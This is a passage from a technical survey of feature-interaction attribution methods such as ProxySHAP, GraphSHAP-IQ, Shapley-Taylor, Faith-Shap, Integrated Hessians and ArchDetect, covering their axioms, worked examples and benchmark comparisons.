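The correction introduces the sampling noise described above. It usually improves the scores of single features but can worsen those of larger sets. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly when there are fewer than 30 features or when the number of evaluations is much larger than $n^{k-1}$. Without the correction, ProxySHAP gives a zero score to any set of features that never appear together on a path through a tree, even if they interact in the original model.

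Thies and colleagues compared the methods on 54 tabular, image, text and graph datasets. They measured the squared error relative to the size of the true interactions. ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude. It also worked with more than 1,000 features. Tuning the trees reduced its error further but took much longer.

Exact interaction scores are infeasible to compute for most models with many features, so Thies and colleagues evaluated every set of features only for problems with at most 25 features. For larger tables, they used tree-based models, because their own algorithm can compute the exact interactions in those models. They acknowledge that this choice may favour a tree-based approximation, but ProxySHAP kept its advantage in tests on other kinds of model, including transformers and graph networks.

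There were no exact scores to use as a reference for CLIP, which compares images with text. The test covered explanations of 200 image–text pairs with about 60 to 72 features each, and measured how the model's output changed when the features that the explanation ranked highest were added or removed. ProxySHAP did better on this test than ProxySPEX and the original regression method. The correction made it about ten times slower without improving the result.

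The Python library shapiq (Muschalik et al., 2024) implements many of these estimators. PolySHAP extends the library, and the ProxySHAP experiments use it.

### Using architecture to compute the same scores

Knowing a network's architecture can also reduce the computation needed for a model-agnostic score. GraphSHAP-IQ, which Muschalik and colleagues published in 2025, does this for graph neural networks. In a network with $L$ layers, a node's final signal depends only on its neighbourhood, the nodes at most $L$ steps away. If the network adds up a linear function of these signals, its output is a sum of terms that each depend on one neighbourhood. Any set of nodes not contained in a single neighbourhood therefore has a pure interaction of zero.

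For example, in a two-layer network on a chain of 30 nodes, each neighbourhood contains at most five nodes, so we need at most $30\times2^5=960$ evaluations to find every pure interaction, instead of about a billion. We can then compute the exact Shapley interaction index from these values. The architecture determines which evaluations we can skip, but the result is the same as if we had evaluated every set. The saving disappears if a few layers connect most of the graph, or if a nonlinear function combines the nodes' signals at the end.

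In *TN-SHAP-G*, Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) use the structure of the input graph but assume nothing about the model's layers. They train a tensor network to approximate the model's outputs when different nodes are absent. A tensor network represents a very large table as many small, connected ones. Each node has a small table connected to its neighbours' tables, and the size of these connections limits how complex the interactions between distant parts of the graph can be.

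To get interaction scores, they extend $v$ to nodes that are present with some probability. For "actually not bad", if each word is present with probability $z_i$, the expected output is

$$\tilde v(z)=-z_1-2z_2+4z_1z_2+2z_1z_2z_3.$$

Its mixed derivative with respect to $z_1$ and $z_2$ is $4+2z_3$. If we set all the probabilities to $t$ and average over $t$ from 0 to 1, we get 5, the Shapley interaction index. The tensor network lets us calculate these derivatives with little computation and no further evaluations of the original model.

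The scores are exact for the tensor network but only approximate for the original model. If the tensor network's output is within $\varepsilon$ of the model's for every set of nodes, the score of a pair is within $4\varepsilon$ of the model's exact score, because a mixed difference combines four outputs. Heidari and Rabusseau compared their scores with the model's exact scores on graphs of at most 20 nodes, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores are proportional. On Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules, the average similarity was 0.993 for single nodes and 0.969 for pairs. For triples, the similarity was 0.48 under uniform sampling. Including sets that differ only in a few connected nodes raised it to 0.91.

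GraphSHAP-IQ is faster for a single explanation. On 20 Mutagenicity graphs, it took 11.6 seconds, compared with 197.8 seconds for TN-SHAP-G, which spent most of that time on training. TN-SHAP-G was faster for 100 repeated queries on each graph, taking 406.7 seconds compared with 1,158.1 seconds for GraphSHAP-IQ. This advantage matters less if the queries are for the same scores, because a user could store GraphSHAP-IQ's exact results from the first query. TN-SHAP-G is more useful for models that GraphSHAP-IQ does not cover, though interactions between many distant nodes would require larger connections and more training data.

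Neural Interaction Detection requires a network's weights, but it can be applied indirectly to a model whose weights are hidden. In *Can I trust you more?* (2018), Tsang, Sun and colleagues vary an input slightly, record the model's outputs and train a small neural network to predict them. They then apply Neural Interaction Detection to the small network's weights. Because they vary the features independently, correlations in the original data do not weaken the interactions. The small network can overfit when there are more features than samples, so for images they recommend grouping pixels into larger regions first. The method also has the weaknesses of other weight-based measures, including the lack of implementation invariance.

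## Axioms, and why two measures give different numbers for one function

Two interaction measures can give the same pair of features different scores for the same function and input without either being wrong, because their formulas reflect different choices. Researchers usually compare these choices through axioms, which are properties that a measure's scores must have for every function.

### Five axioms

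Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the input and $x'$ the baseline. The main axioms are:

- Completeness: the scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$.
- Linearity: the scores for $af+bg$ are $a$ times the scores for $f$ plus $b$ times the scores for $g$.
- Null feature: if $f$ does not depend on a feature, every set containing that feature scores zero.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values and equal baselines, their scores are equal, both alone and in combination with other features.
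- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function receive the same scores.

Janizek and colleagues argue that without completeness, the size of an interaction score has no clear relation to the output. Linearity lets us score a function term by term, as the calculations below do.

The table covers measures described in earlier sections and assumes a fixed baseline. *Faith-Shap* gives the first four columns for the Shapley and Banzhaf indices. Janizek and colleagues give the row for Integrated Hessians, except for the restriction to smooth networks. The other entries follow from the formulas.

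| Measure | Completeness | Linearity | Null feature | Symmetry | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure interactions, all orders | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley-Taylor | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Faith-Shap | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley interaction index | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Banzhaf interaction index | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Integrated Hessians | yes | yes | yes | yes | smooth networks only |
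| Group total | only for disjoint sets that contain every interaction | yes | no | yes | yes |
| ArchDetect | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Neural Interaction Detection | no | no | no | no | no |

ArchDetect fails linearity because it squares mixed differences. The group total fails the null-feature axiom because adding an irrelevant feature to a set leaves the set's total unchanged.

Neural Interaction Detection (NID) fails every axiom because it computes scores from a network's weights rather than its outputs. If two identical hidden units have output weights of 1 and $-1$, they cancel and the function doesn't depend on its inputs, but NID still gives those inputs a positive score. NID also violates symmetry. A network can compute $x_1+x_2+x_3$ with shared units for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and separate units for $x_3$. The function is symmetric in $x_2$ and $x_3$, but NID gives $\{1,2\}$ a positive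 score and $\{1,3\}$ a score of zero.

Other methods that use a network's layers can also violate implementation invariance. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that mostly score single features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) count layer-wise relevance propagation as implementation invariant only for its standard rules on certain architectures.

The null-feature column would change if the values of absent features depended on the present ones, because a feature that the function ignores could get a non-zero score through its correlation with other features.

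### The argument for implementation invariance

NID gives the pair in $x_1+x_2$ a strength of 2 or 0, depending on whether the network uses shared or separate hidden units. Janizek and colleagues consider this a defect, because the scores may then reflect unimportant details of the network's structure. Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. A feature interaction is a property of the function from inputs to output.
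2. Networks that give the same output for every input compute the same function, and therefore have the same interactions.
3. A measure of interaction should give equal scores to equal interactions.

The formal definition of interaction uses only the function, not the network's weights or layers, so a measure of interaction must be implementation invariant.

Someone who studies a network's mechanism can reject that premise, because they want to know how the network computes its output, and two networks may compute the same function in different ways. The difference can matter in practice, for example when pruning. Removing one hidden unit from $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\text{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)$ leaves a function with an interaction, while removing one from the version with separate units leaves a function that is still additive. NID's scores reflect this difference between the two networks, which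 an invariant measure cannot detect.

Which side is right depends on the question. To find out whether a credit model lets age change the effect of income, we need only the function, and a score that varies between networks that compute the same function is unreliable evidence. To decide which units to edit or prune, we need to know about the implementation. But a score that depends on the implementation supports only the claim that two inputs meet at a unit, and we need a separate test to find out whether they interact in the model's predictions.

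An interest in mechanism does not justify every failure of invariance. Persistence Interaction Detection can change its ranking when we double the weights into a ReLU unit and halve the weight out of it. This rescaling changes neither the function nor the route that any input takes to the output, so even someone interested in the mechanism would want the ranking to stay the same. An interest in mechanism also does not justify NID's failures of invariance when NID is used for its original purpose of finding statistical interactions, because these are a property of the function.

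Even a measure that assigns zero to every pair of features satisfies implementation invariance, so the axiom can be used to rule out a measure but not to show that it is useful.

### A product of three features

With a baseline of zeros, the function $f=x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ outputs 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise, so the only non-zero pure interaction is the triple's, which is 1. A measure that scores only single features and pairs has to distribute that 1 among them.

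By symmetry, all three features must get the same score $a$ and all three pairs the same score $b$. Completeness then requires

$$3a+3b=1.$$

If we scored only single features, the equation would be $3a=1$, which has one solution. This is why, once we have chosen a value function, the axioms give single features a unique score, the Shapley value. With pairs included, any $a$ and $b$ that add up to $1/3$ satisfy the equation. *Faith-Shap* states that, in general, the four axioms other than implementation invariance no longer determine the scores above order one.

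| Measure | Each feature | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1/9 | 2/9 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |

Shapley-Taylor gives each feature its main effect, which is 0, and divides the triple's effect equally among the pairs.

Faith-Shap chooses the scores whose sums best reproduce the model's outputs. With one feature present, the sum is $a$, and with two present it is $2a+b=a+\frac13$. The true output is 0 in both cases, and the two cases have equal weight here, so we minimise

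$$a^2+\left(a+\tfrac13\right)^2.$$

The minimum is at $a=-\frac16$, which gives $b=\frac12$. The score $a$ is negative because the fit balances errors across subsets, even though no feature lowers the output. With these scores, the squared errors over all subsets add up to $1/6$, compared with $1/3$ for Shapley-Taylor.

Integrated Hessians applies Integrated Gradients twice. The first application gives each feature a third of the product, $x_1x_2x_3/3$. The second splits each of those scores into thirds again, so each entry in the feature-by-feature table is $1/9$. The pair's score of $2/9$ counts both orderings, $\Gamma_{12}$ and $\Gamma_{21}$. Some papers report only one ordering, which halves the score.

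The Shapley interaction index averages the pair's mixed difference, which is 0 without the third feature and 1 with it, giving the pair a score of 1/2. The index's single-feature scores already add up to the function's output, so including the pair scores makes the total exceed the output.

### Products of two features and exponents

With only two features, there are no interactions larger than a pair to distribute. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a baseline of zeros, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap both assign 1 to the pair and 0 to each feature. Integrated Hessians assigns $1/2$ to the pair and $1/4$ to each feature, so half of the output goes to main effects even though neither feature changes the output on its own.

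This sharing can hide a real main effect. In $x_1x_2-\frac14x_1-\frac14x_2$ at $(1,1)$, each feature alone lowers the output by $1/4$. Integrated Hessians adds $1/4$ from the product to each feature's main effect, so both main effects become zero.

The gap also contradicts Sarpong and Commey's description of the order-two Shapley-Taylor index as a sampling-based approximation of Integrated Hessians. For $x_1x_2$, the exact values are 1 and $1/2$ respectively, so more sampling would not make them equal.

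For the input $(1,1)$, the function $x_1^2x_2$ has the same output as $x_1x_2$ when both features are present, which is 1, and the same output otherwise, which is 0. We call a measure on-off if it evaluates the model only where each feature has its input value or its baseline value. An on-off measure uses the same four outputs for both functions, so it must give them the same scores.

Integrated Hessians gives different scores because it also uses the slopes between the baseline and the input. For a monomial $x_1^{m_1}\cdots x_n^{m_n}$ with a baseline of zeros, let $M$ be the sum of the exponents. At a fraction $t$ of the way to the input, the slope in $x_i$ times $x_i$'s distance from the baseline is $m_it^{M-1}$ times the final output. Averaging over $t$ gives feature $i$ a share of $m_i/M$. Applying the method again gives

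$$\text{share of the pair } i,j=\frac{2m_im_j}{M^2},\qquad \text{share of feature } i=\frac{m_i^2}{M^2}.$$

| Function at $(1,1)$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| $x_1^2x_2$ | 4/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 |

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use a more extreme example, $x_1^{100}x_2$ at $(2,2)$, to argue for gradient methods. The Shapley value divides the output of $2^{101}$ equally between the features, which they call unsophisticated, whereas Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a share of $100/101$. The equal division still makes sense, because setting either feature to zero removes the whole output. But raising $x_1$ by 1% increases the output by about 170%, while raising $x_2$ by 1% increases it by only 1%. The methods give different answers because the Shapley value describes the effect of removing features, while Integrated Gradients describes the effect of small changes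 to them.

### How measures distribute pure interactions

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain all of these results with one decomposition. Given a baseline, any function of continuous inputs equals a sum

$$f(x)=\sum_S f_S(x),$$

where each term $f_S$ either is zero or depends on exactly the features in $S$, and is zero whenever any of those features equals its baseline value. They call the terms synergy functions and prove that there is only one such decomposition.

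This is because we can find the terms one at a time. Setting every feature except $x_1$ to its baseline removes all terms that involve other features, leaving the constant plus $f_{\{1\}}$. Letting $x_2$ vary as well adds only $f_{\{2\}}$, which we find in the same way, and $f_{\{1,2\}}$, which is what remains after subtracting the known terms. Continuing through larger sets gives every term. The formula for the pure interaction gives each $f_S$ when we treat it as a function of the input instead of a number for one input. For example, with a baseline of zeros, $3+x_1^2+\sin x_2+x_1x_2^2$ has the constant 3, the main effects $x_1^2$ and $\sin x_2$, and the pure interaction $x_1x_2^2$.

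The decomposition is unique only for a given baseline. At $(2,2)$, for example, the pure interaction in $x_1x_2$ is 4 with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and 1 with a baseline of $(1,1)$.

If a measure is linear, its scores for $f$ are the sums of its scores for these terms, so we can describe the measure by how it distributes each term. Completeness requires the measure to distribute the whole term, and the null-feature axiom allows only subsets of $S$ to receive a share. For on-off measures, symmetry requires subsets of the same size to receive equal shares.

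Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add an axiom called the baseline test for interactions. If a measure scores sets of up to $k$ features, it must assign a pure interaction of $k$ or fewer features entirely to the set of those features. Integrated Hessians fails this test because it assigns part of $x_1x_2$ to main effects. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose an augmented version that assigns each pure interaction of one or two features to its own set and applies Integrated Hessians only to the rest of the function. The augmented version gives the pair in $x_1x_2$ a score of 1, but its scores for $x_1x_2x_3$ are still $1/9$ and $2/9$.

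For gradient methods, the terms can be even simpler, namely monomials in $x-x'$. A function is analytic if it equals its Taylor series, which is an infinite sum of these monomials. If a measure is linear, and its scores for longer and longer Taylor approximations approach its scores for the function itself, then its scores for monomials determine its scores for every analytic function. Linearity gives the scores for each approximation from the scores for its monomials, and the limit of those scores gives the scores for the function. The result covers networks with sigmoid or softmax layers. ReLU networks are not analytic, but smooth approximations of them are.

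To design a gradient measure, it is therefore enough to decide how to divide a monomial. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose one called Sum of Powers, which gives a monomial of more than $k$ features only to sets of exactly $k$, in proportion to the sum of the exponents in each set. For $x_1^2x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, scored up to pairs, the results are:

| Measure | $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$, each | $\{2,3\}$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ and $x_3$, each |
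|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of Powers | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/16 |

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any one measure is best. They suggest measures such as Shapley-Taylor and Sum of Powers for finding strong interactions of one chosen size, and measures such as Integrated Hessians for showing interactions of all sizes up to $k$. According to *Faith-Shap*, Shapley-Taylor gives too much weight to the largest sets, which makes the scores of both large and small sets less useful.

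### When measures agree

The same approach shows when measures must agree. For the on-off measures below, a pair's score is a weighted sum of the pure interactions that contain it:

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{T\supseteq\{i,j\}}w_{|T|}\,m(T).$$

The weight $w_t$ is the share that a pair receives from a pure interaction of order $t$. Adding up each measure's context weights gives these shares:

| Measure | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order $t$ |
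|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure interaction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 for $t>2$ |
| Shapley-Taylor, $k=2$ | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | $2/(t(t-1))$ |
| Faith-Shap, $k=2$ | 1 | 1/2 | 3/10 | $6/(t(t+1))$ |
| Shapley interaction index | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | $1/(t-1)$ |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | $1/2^{t-2}$ |
| Integrated Hessians, exponents of 1 | 1/2 | 2/9 | 1/8 | $2/t^2$ |

All the on-off measures in the table give a pair the same score if no larger pure interaction contains it. If the largest interactions are triples, Faith-Shap, the Shapley interaction index and the Banzhaf index still agree. This is why Faith-Shap and the Shapley interaction index both gave "not" and "bad" a score of 5 in "actually not bad", while Shapley-Taylor gave 4.67. If interactions involve four or more features, all the measures can differ.

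*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for single features. If two explanations replace absent features in the same way, the difference between their scores for a feature is a weighted sum of the pure interactions that contain it, so the scores are equal when there are no interactions.

Measures can also rank pairs the same way but give them different values. If a function contains only single features and products of two features, all with exponents of 1, and the baseline is zero, Integrated Hessians gives every pair half its on-off score, so the ranking stays the same. The Shapley and Banzhaf indices also give the same ranking if all the interactions involve the same number of features, because switching between these indices multiplies every pair's score by the same factor.

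More generally, every on-off measure in the table ranks one pair above another if the pure interactions containing the first pair have a larger total at order two and at least as large a total at every higher order. This holds because none of the shares is negative.

Otherwise, both the values and the ranking can differ. Take $0.4x_1x_2+x_3x_4x_5$ with all features equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros:

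| Measure | $\{1,2\}$ | $\{3,4\}$ | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure interaction | 0.4 | 0 | $\{1,2\}$ |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.4 | 0.33 | $\{1,2\}$ |
| Faith-Shap, Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices | 0.4 | 0.5 | $\{3,4\}$ |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.2 | 0.22 | $\{3,4\}$ |

Two measures can even give the same interaction opposite signs. For $x_1x_2-2.5x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, Shapley-Taylor gives the pair $\{1,2\}$ a score of 0.17, while Faith-Shap gives it $-0.25$. Saying that the two features "interact positively" therefore means little unless we name the measure.

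### The causes of disagreement

Exact scores differ because of five choices. Each row of this table shows how changing one of them affects the score of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Every input is 1, and the baseline is 0 unless the table gives another.

| Choice | Function | Comparison | Scores of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $x_1x_2$ | mixed difference from $(0,0)$ or from $(1,0)$ | 1 and 0 |
| Context | $x_1x_2x_3$ | mixed difference with $x_3$ absent or present | 0 and 1 |
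| Path | $x_1x_2$ | Integrated Hessians on a straight line, or moving $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ | 1/2 and 0 |
| Sharing of higher orders | $x_1x_2x_3$ | Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap | 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Implementation | $x_1+x_2$ | NID with shared or separate units | 2 and 0 |

In the row for paths, the output stays at zero when $x_1$ moves, because $x_2$ is still zero. It rises only when $x_2$ moves, so the whole increase goes to the main effect of $x_2$. As Sarpong and Commey explain for Integrated Gradients, the scores add up to the same total along any path, because the total depends only on the endpoints. We therefore cannot use completeness to choose a path.

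When a measure averages over contexts in which other features are switched on or off, the weights it gives those contexts also determine how much of each higher-order interaction a pair receives. Shapley-Taylor gives more weight to contexts with few features on, where larger interactions are mostly inactive, so a pair receives less of them. Integrated Hessians does not average over on-off contexts, so the choice of context and the sharing of higher-order interactions are separate.

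If the baseline is a distribution, the choice of distribution can change a feature's effect even when that feature doesn't interact with any other. Herbinger and colleagues illustrate this with $3X_1X_2+X_3+2X_4$, where $X_1$ is normally distributed around zero, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are each $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $X_4$ is normally distributed around $X_3$. Suppose all features except $X_4$ are absent. If we draw their values independently of $X_4$, the effect of $X_4$ is $2x_4$. If we draw them from cases with the same $X_4$, the effect also includes the expected value of $X_3$ in those cases, because $X_3$ and $X_4$ are correlated.

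In this function, the effect of $X_1$ also depends on context. It is $3x_1x_2$ when the other features are present and zero when they are absent, because the two values of $X_2$ then cancel out.

### Dividing the data until explanations agree

Herbinger and colleagues' method, GRANITE, divides the data into regions where two explanations agree more closely. It chooses splits as a decision tree does, but minimises the average difference between the explanations instead of the prediction error. In the example, splitting on $X_2$ makes the effect of $X_1$ equal to $3x_1$ in one region and $-3x_1$ in the other, whether the other features are present or absent. Splitting on $X_3$ removes the disagreement over $X_4$.

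The split on $X_2$ identifies the feature that changes the effect of $X_1$, but the resulting agreement does not show which of the original scores was right. The interaction still exists as a difference between the regions.

Continuous features are also harder to divide. Suppose the function is $x_1x_2$, with independent features uniform between $-1$ and $1$. If we divide the range of $x_2$ into $k$ equal regions, a fraction $1/k^2$ of the interaction's variance remains within them. Two regions leave a quarter of the variance and ten leave 1%, but Herbinger and colleagues also want to keep the number of regions small enough for people to interpret them.

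### What a disagreement can reveal

Sarpong and Commey describe a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods for scoring single features on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey argue that such disagreement is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, a baseline, a path and a distribution of altered inputs, and that it otherwise reflects differences in those choices.

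If two features do not interact, their mixed difference is zero for every fixed baseline. So if two fixed baselines give different mixed differences for the same pair of features, at least one difference is non-zero and the features interact. This does not hold for baselines that depend on the features present, because correlation alone can then produce a non-zero mixed difference.

Their principle is more useful as advice on designing a comparison, because a disagreement is easier to interpret when only one choice differs. With the same value function, for example, the Shapley interaction index of a pair minus its Shapley-Taylor score is

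$$\sum_{T\supsetneq\{i,j\}}\frac{|T|-2}{|T|(|T|-1)}\,m(T).$$

Pairwise interactions contribute nothing to this difference, so a non-zero value means that the pair belongs to a larger interaction. For "not" and "bad", the difference is $5-4.67=0.33$, one-sixth of the three-word interaction of 2. A difference of zero does not rule out larger interactions, because those with opposite signs can cancel.

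This test requires accurate scores. Sarpong and Commey recommend that, before reporting a disagreement, researchers check that both methods explain the same output with the same features, compare the methods' value functions and baselines, and measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget. In the example, sampling errors of 0.2 in each score could produce a difference of 0.33 even if the words had no three-way interaction.

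## Experiments that test the measures against known interactions

Interaction scores are hard to check on an ordinary trained network because nobody knows which interactions it has learned. Researchers have therefore tested the measures on functions they wrote themselves and on networks that learned a known rule perfectly. The same measure can rank first in one test and last in another. Most of these reversals have an identifiable cause, such as the baseline, the size of the interactions or the quality of an estimate.

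### Large interactions among 40 features

In 2020, Tsang and colleagues tested ArchDetect, the detection step of Archipelago, on four functions of 40 features. Every feature is 1 at the input and $-1$ at the baseline, and every function includes a main effect for each feature. $F_1$ adds products of two features. The other functions each add two logical ANDs, which output 1 when all their conditions hold and $-1$ otherwise:

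- $F_2$: features 1–20 all have their input values; features 11–30 all have their input values.
- $F_3$: features 1–20 all have their baseline values; features 11–30 all have their input values.
- $F_4$: features 1 and 2 have their input values and feature 3 its baseline value; features 11–30 all have their input values.

The table shows the AUC for telling interacting pairs from the rest. Integrated Hessians needs derivatives, so it has a score only for $F_1$.

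| Method | $F_1$ | $F_2$ | $F_3$ | $F_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArchDetect | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Two-way ANOVA | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.0 | – | – | – |

All the methods do well on $F_1$, where no interaction involves more than two features. Their performance differs on the functions that contain ANDs of 20 features. In $F_2$, two features have a non-zero mixed difference only when the other 18 features of an AND containing both are present. ArchDetect always checks the context in which every other feature is present, so it cannot miss this case. Tsang and colleagues chose $F_2$, $F_3$ and $F_4$ to suit the contexts that ArchDetect checks. ArchDetect can miss interactions of four or more features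 that require some to be present and others absent, but none of the functions has an interaction of this kind.

The Shapley interaction index scores low because its values were approximated. A pair receives a share of $1/(t-1)$ from a pure interaction of order $t$. Each AND in $F_2$ has a pure interaction of size 2 and order 20, so the exact index would give every interacting pair at least $2/19\approx0.105$ and every other pair zero, for an AUC of 1 rather than 0.50. Exact scores for 40 features would normally take about a trillion evaluations, so the published figures must come from an estimate that rarely included the right context. If each feature were present with probability $1/2$, a random context would contain all 18 necessary features about once in 262,000 draws.

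Sampling can also explain why Shapley-Taylor did better on $F_3$. The method puts the features in a random order and uses those that come before both members of the pair as context. The AND of baseline values in $F_3$ requires that none of the other 18 features come before both members, which has probability $1/10$. The ANDs in $F_2$ require that all 18 do, which has probability $1/190$.

Tsang and colleagues also tested whether two contexts are enough for trained networks. They listed the top 5 or 10 pairs for BERT on film reviews and for ResNet152, an image classifier, on 100 photographs, then added contexts one at a time. The lists changed considerably when they went from one of ArchDetect's two contexts to both, and much less when they then added random contexts. Averaging explains some of this stability, because each new context has less weight than the one before. But the large initial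 change is evidence that, in trained networks, the strongest pairs when all other features are present are often not the strongest when those features are absent.

### Agreement with human labels

Tsang and colleagues compared the scores from ArchAttribute, Archipelago's attribution step, with human judgements. For film reviews, they correlated the scores for phrases with people's ratings of the phrases' sentiment on a five-point scale. For photographs, they measured how well the scores identified the segments that people had labelled with the class ResNet152 predicted. Both tests used only the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores, but Tsang and colleagues report similar results for other cut-offs.

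| Method | Correlation with phrase ratings | AUC for image segments |
|---|---|---|
| ArchAttribute | 0.836 | 0.919 |
| Sampling and Occlusion | 0.794 | – |
| Sampling and Contextual Decomposition | 0.742 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.737 | 0.786 |
| Drop in output when the set is removed | 0.639 | 0.705 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.286 | 0.626 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.128 | – |
| Shapley interaction index | −0.018 | 0.530 |

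The methods at the bottom of the table ran only on pairs of features because larger sets took too long. They also measure mixed differences, whereas people rated whole phrases. A rating of "bad, awful" reflects the group total, and a correct mixed difference can have the opposite sign. This is also why Integrated Gradients, which scores words one at a time and ignores interactions, does far better than Integrated Hessians.

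Janizek and colleagues call the comparison with Integrated Hessians faulty. They prove that if a set of features does not interact with features outside it, its ArchAttribute score equals its Group Shapley value, the average change in output from adding the whole set to a context. Adding such a set changes the output by the same amount in every context, so any weighted average of these changes equals the change from the baseline. The human labels are therefore good evidence that ArchAttribute measures the total effect of a phrase or image region, but they do not show how well any method finds interactions.

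### Removing interactions and retraining

A common test for single-feature scores is to replace the features that a method ranks highest, retrain the network, and measure how much the error rises. In 2021, Janizek and colleagues adapted this test to interactions. They could not just replace both features of a pair, because that would also remove main effects. In $x_1+x_2+0.1x_3x_4$, for example, only $x_3$ and $x_4$ interact, but replacing $x_1$ and $x_2$ would raise the error more.

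They therefore kept the features and damaged the labels. The data had ten independent, normally distributed features, and each label was a sum of 20 terms,

$$y=\sum_{k=1}^{20}\alpha_k\,g(x_{i_k},x_{j_k}),$$

with a different random pair in each term and random coefficients $\alpha_k$ that added up to 1. The function $g$ was the product of the two features, their maximum, their minimum, or the hyperbolic tangent or cosine of their sum. A ReLU network with three layers of 64 units explained over 99% of the variation in the labels.

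Janizek and colleagues "removed" an interaction from a data point by multiplying its term in the label by a normally distributed random number. They removed interactions in the order each method ranked them and retrained the network five times at every step. If a method ranks the largest terms early, the first removals add more noise and the error rises faster.

For all five choices of $g$, the error rose faster for Integrated Hessians than for ArchDetect, Neural Interaction Detection, contextual decomposition or the input Hessian. Integrated Hessians did about as well as estimates of the Shapley interaction index and Shapley-Taylor. The results appear as error curves without a table of values, so the exact margins are hard to state.

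Part of the advantage over ArchDetect may come from the scale of the scores. Suppose the label contains $0.1x_1x_2+0.2x_3x_4$, and a data point has $x_1=x_2=2$ and $x_3=x_4=0.5$. With a baseline of zeros, the scores are:

| Pair | Contribution to the label | Integrated Hessians | Input Hessian | ArchDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2$ | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| $x_3, x_4$ | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

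ArchDetect divides the mixed difference by each feature's distance from its baseline, which leaves only the coefficient, and then squares the result. The input Hessian also depends only on the coefficient. Both rank the pair with the smaller contribution first. Neural Interaction Detection is also at a disadvantage because it gives one ranking for the whole dataset, while the largest term varies between data points. The test favours methods that measure how much a pair contributes to a particular prediction, which is a reasonable goal but not the only one.

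### What a benchmark of pairs leaves out

The tie between Integrated Hessians and the Shapley indices is less informative because every term in the benchmark contains only two features. Without interactions among three or more features, the two Shapley indices have identical exact scores, so only sampling error could have made their test results differ. Integrated Hessians also ranks the pairs in the same order when $g$ is a product and the baseline is zero.

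A single three-way term would have distinguished the measures, because they can then rank different pairs first, as the example $0.4x_1x_2+x_3x_4x_5$ showed. But the benchmark would also have needed a rule for which ranking is correct. Adding noise to $x_3x_4x_5$ damages three pairs at once, and the measures differ in how much of that damage they assign to each pair.

### Sensitivity to training, and computation time

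Janizek and colleagues also checked that the scores depend on what a network has learned. They trained a network on a weighted sum of all ten pairwise products of five features. Integrated Hessians' ranking of the interactions in this network had zero correlation with its rankings for an untrained network and for a network trained on shuffled labels. This shows that the scores don't merely reflect the network's structure, but not that they are accurate.

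One timing test compared how long different methods took to compute all pairwise interaction scores for 1,000 inputs on five-layer networks with 5, 50 and 500 features. At 500 features, a sampling estimate of the Shapley interaction index would have taken about 1,000 hours, so that run never finished. Integrated Hessians became faster than several simpler methods as the number of features grew. ArchDetect needs fewer passes through the network in principle, but Integrated Hessians benefits from graphics processors, which can compute many second derivatives in parallel. The 1,000-hour estimate is now out of date because ProxySHAP and similar methods can handle more than 1,000 features.

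### Networks that learned a grammar perfectly

In the tests above, the functions were sums of separate terms. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, instead trained small networks to tell grammatical strings from strings with one altered symbol. They used three artificial languages:

- In the identity language, the first two symbols must be the same and the rest are random.
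- In Dyck-2, round and square brackets must be correctly nested, as in "([])".
- In the palindrome language, each symbol in the first half must match its counterpart in the second half.

The networks classified every training and test string correctly. Jumelet and Zuidema argue that a network can do this only by learning the grammar, because a shortcut would fail on some strings. So they expect the strongest interactions between symbols that the grammar connects, such as an opening bracket and its closing partner. The published results are for LSTMs with one layer of 20 hidden units, and transformers gave similar results.

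To score a measure, the experiments rank each symbol's interactions with the other symbols and record the position of its true partner, from 0 for the weakest interaction to 1 for the strongest. The mean of these positions is the average relative rank, which would be about 0.5 for random scores.

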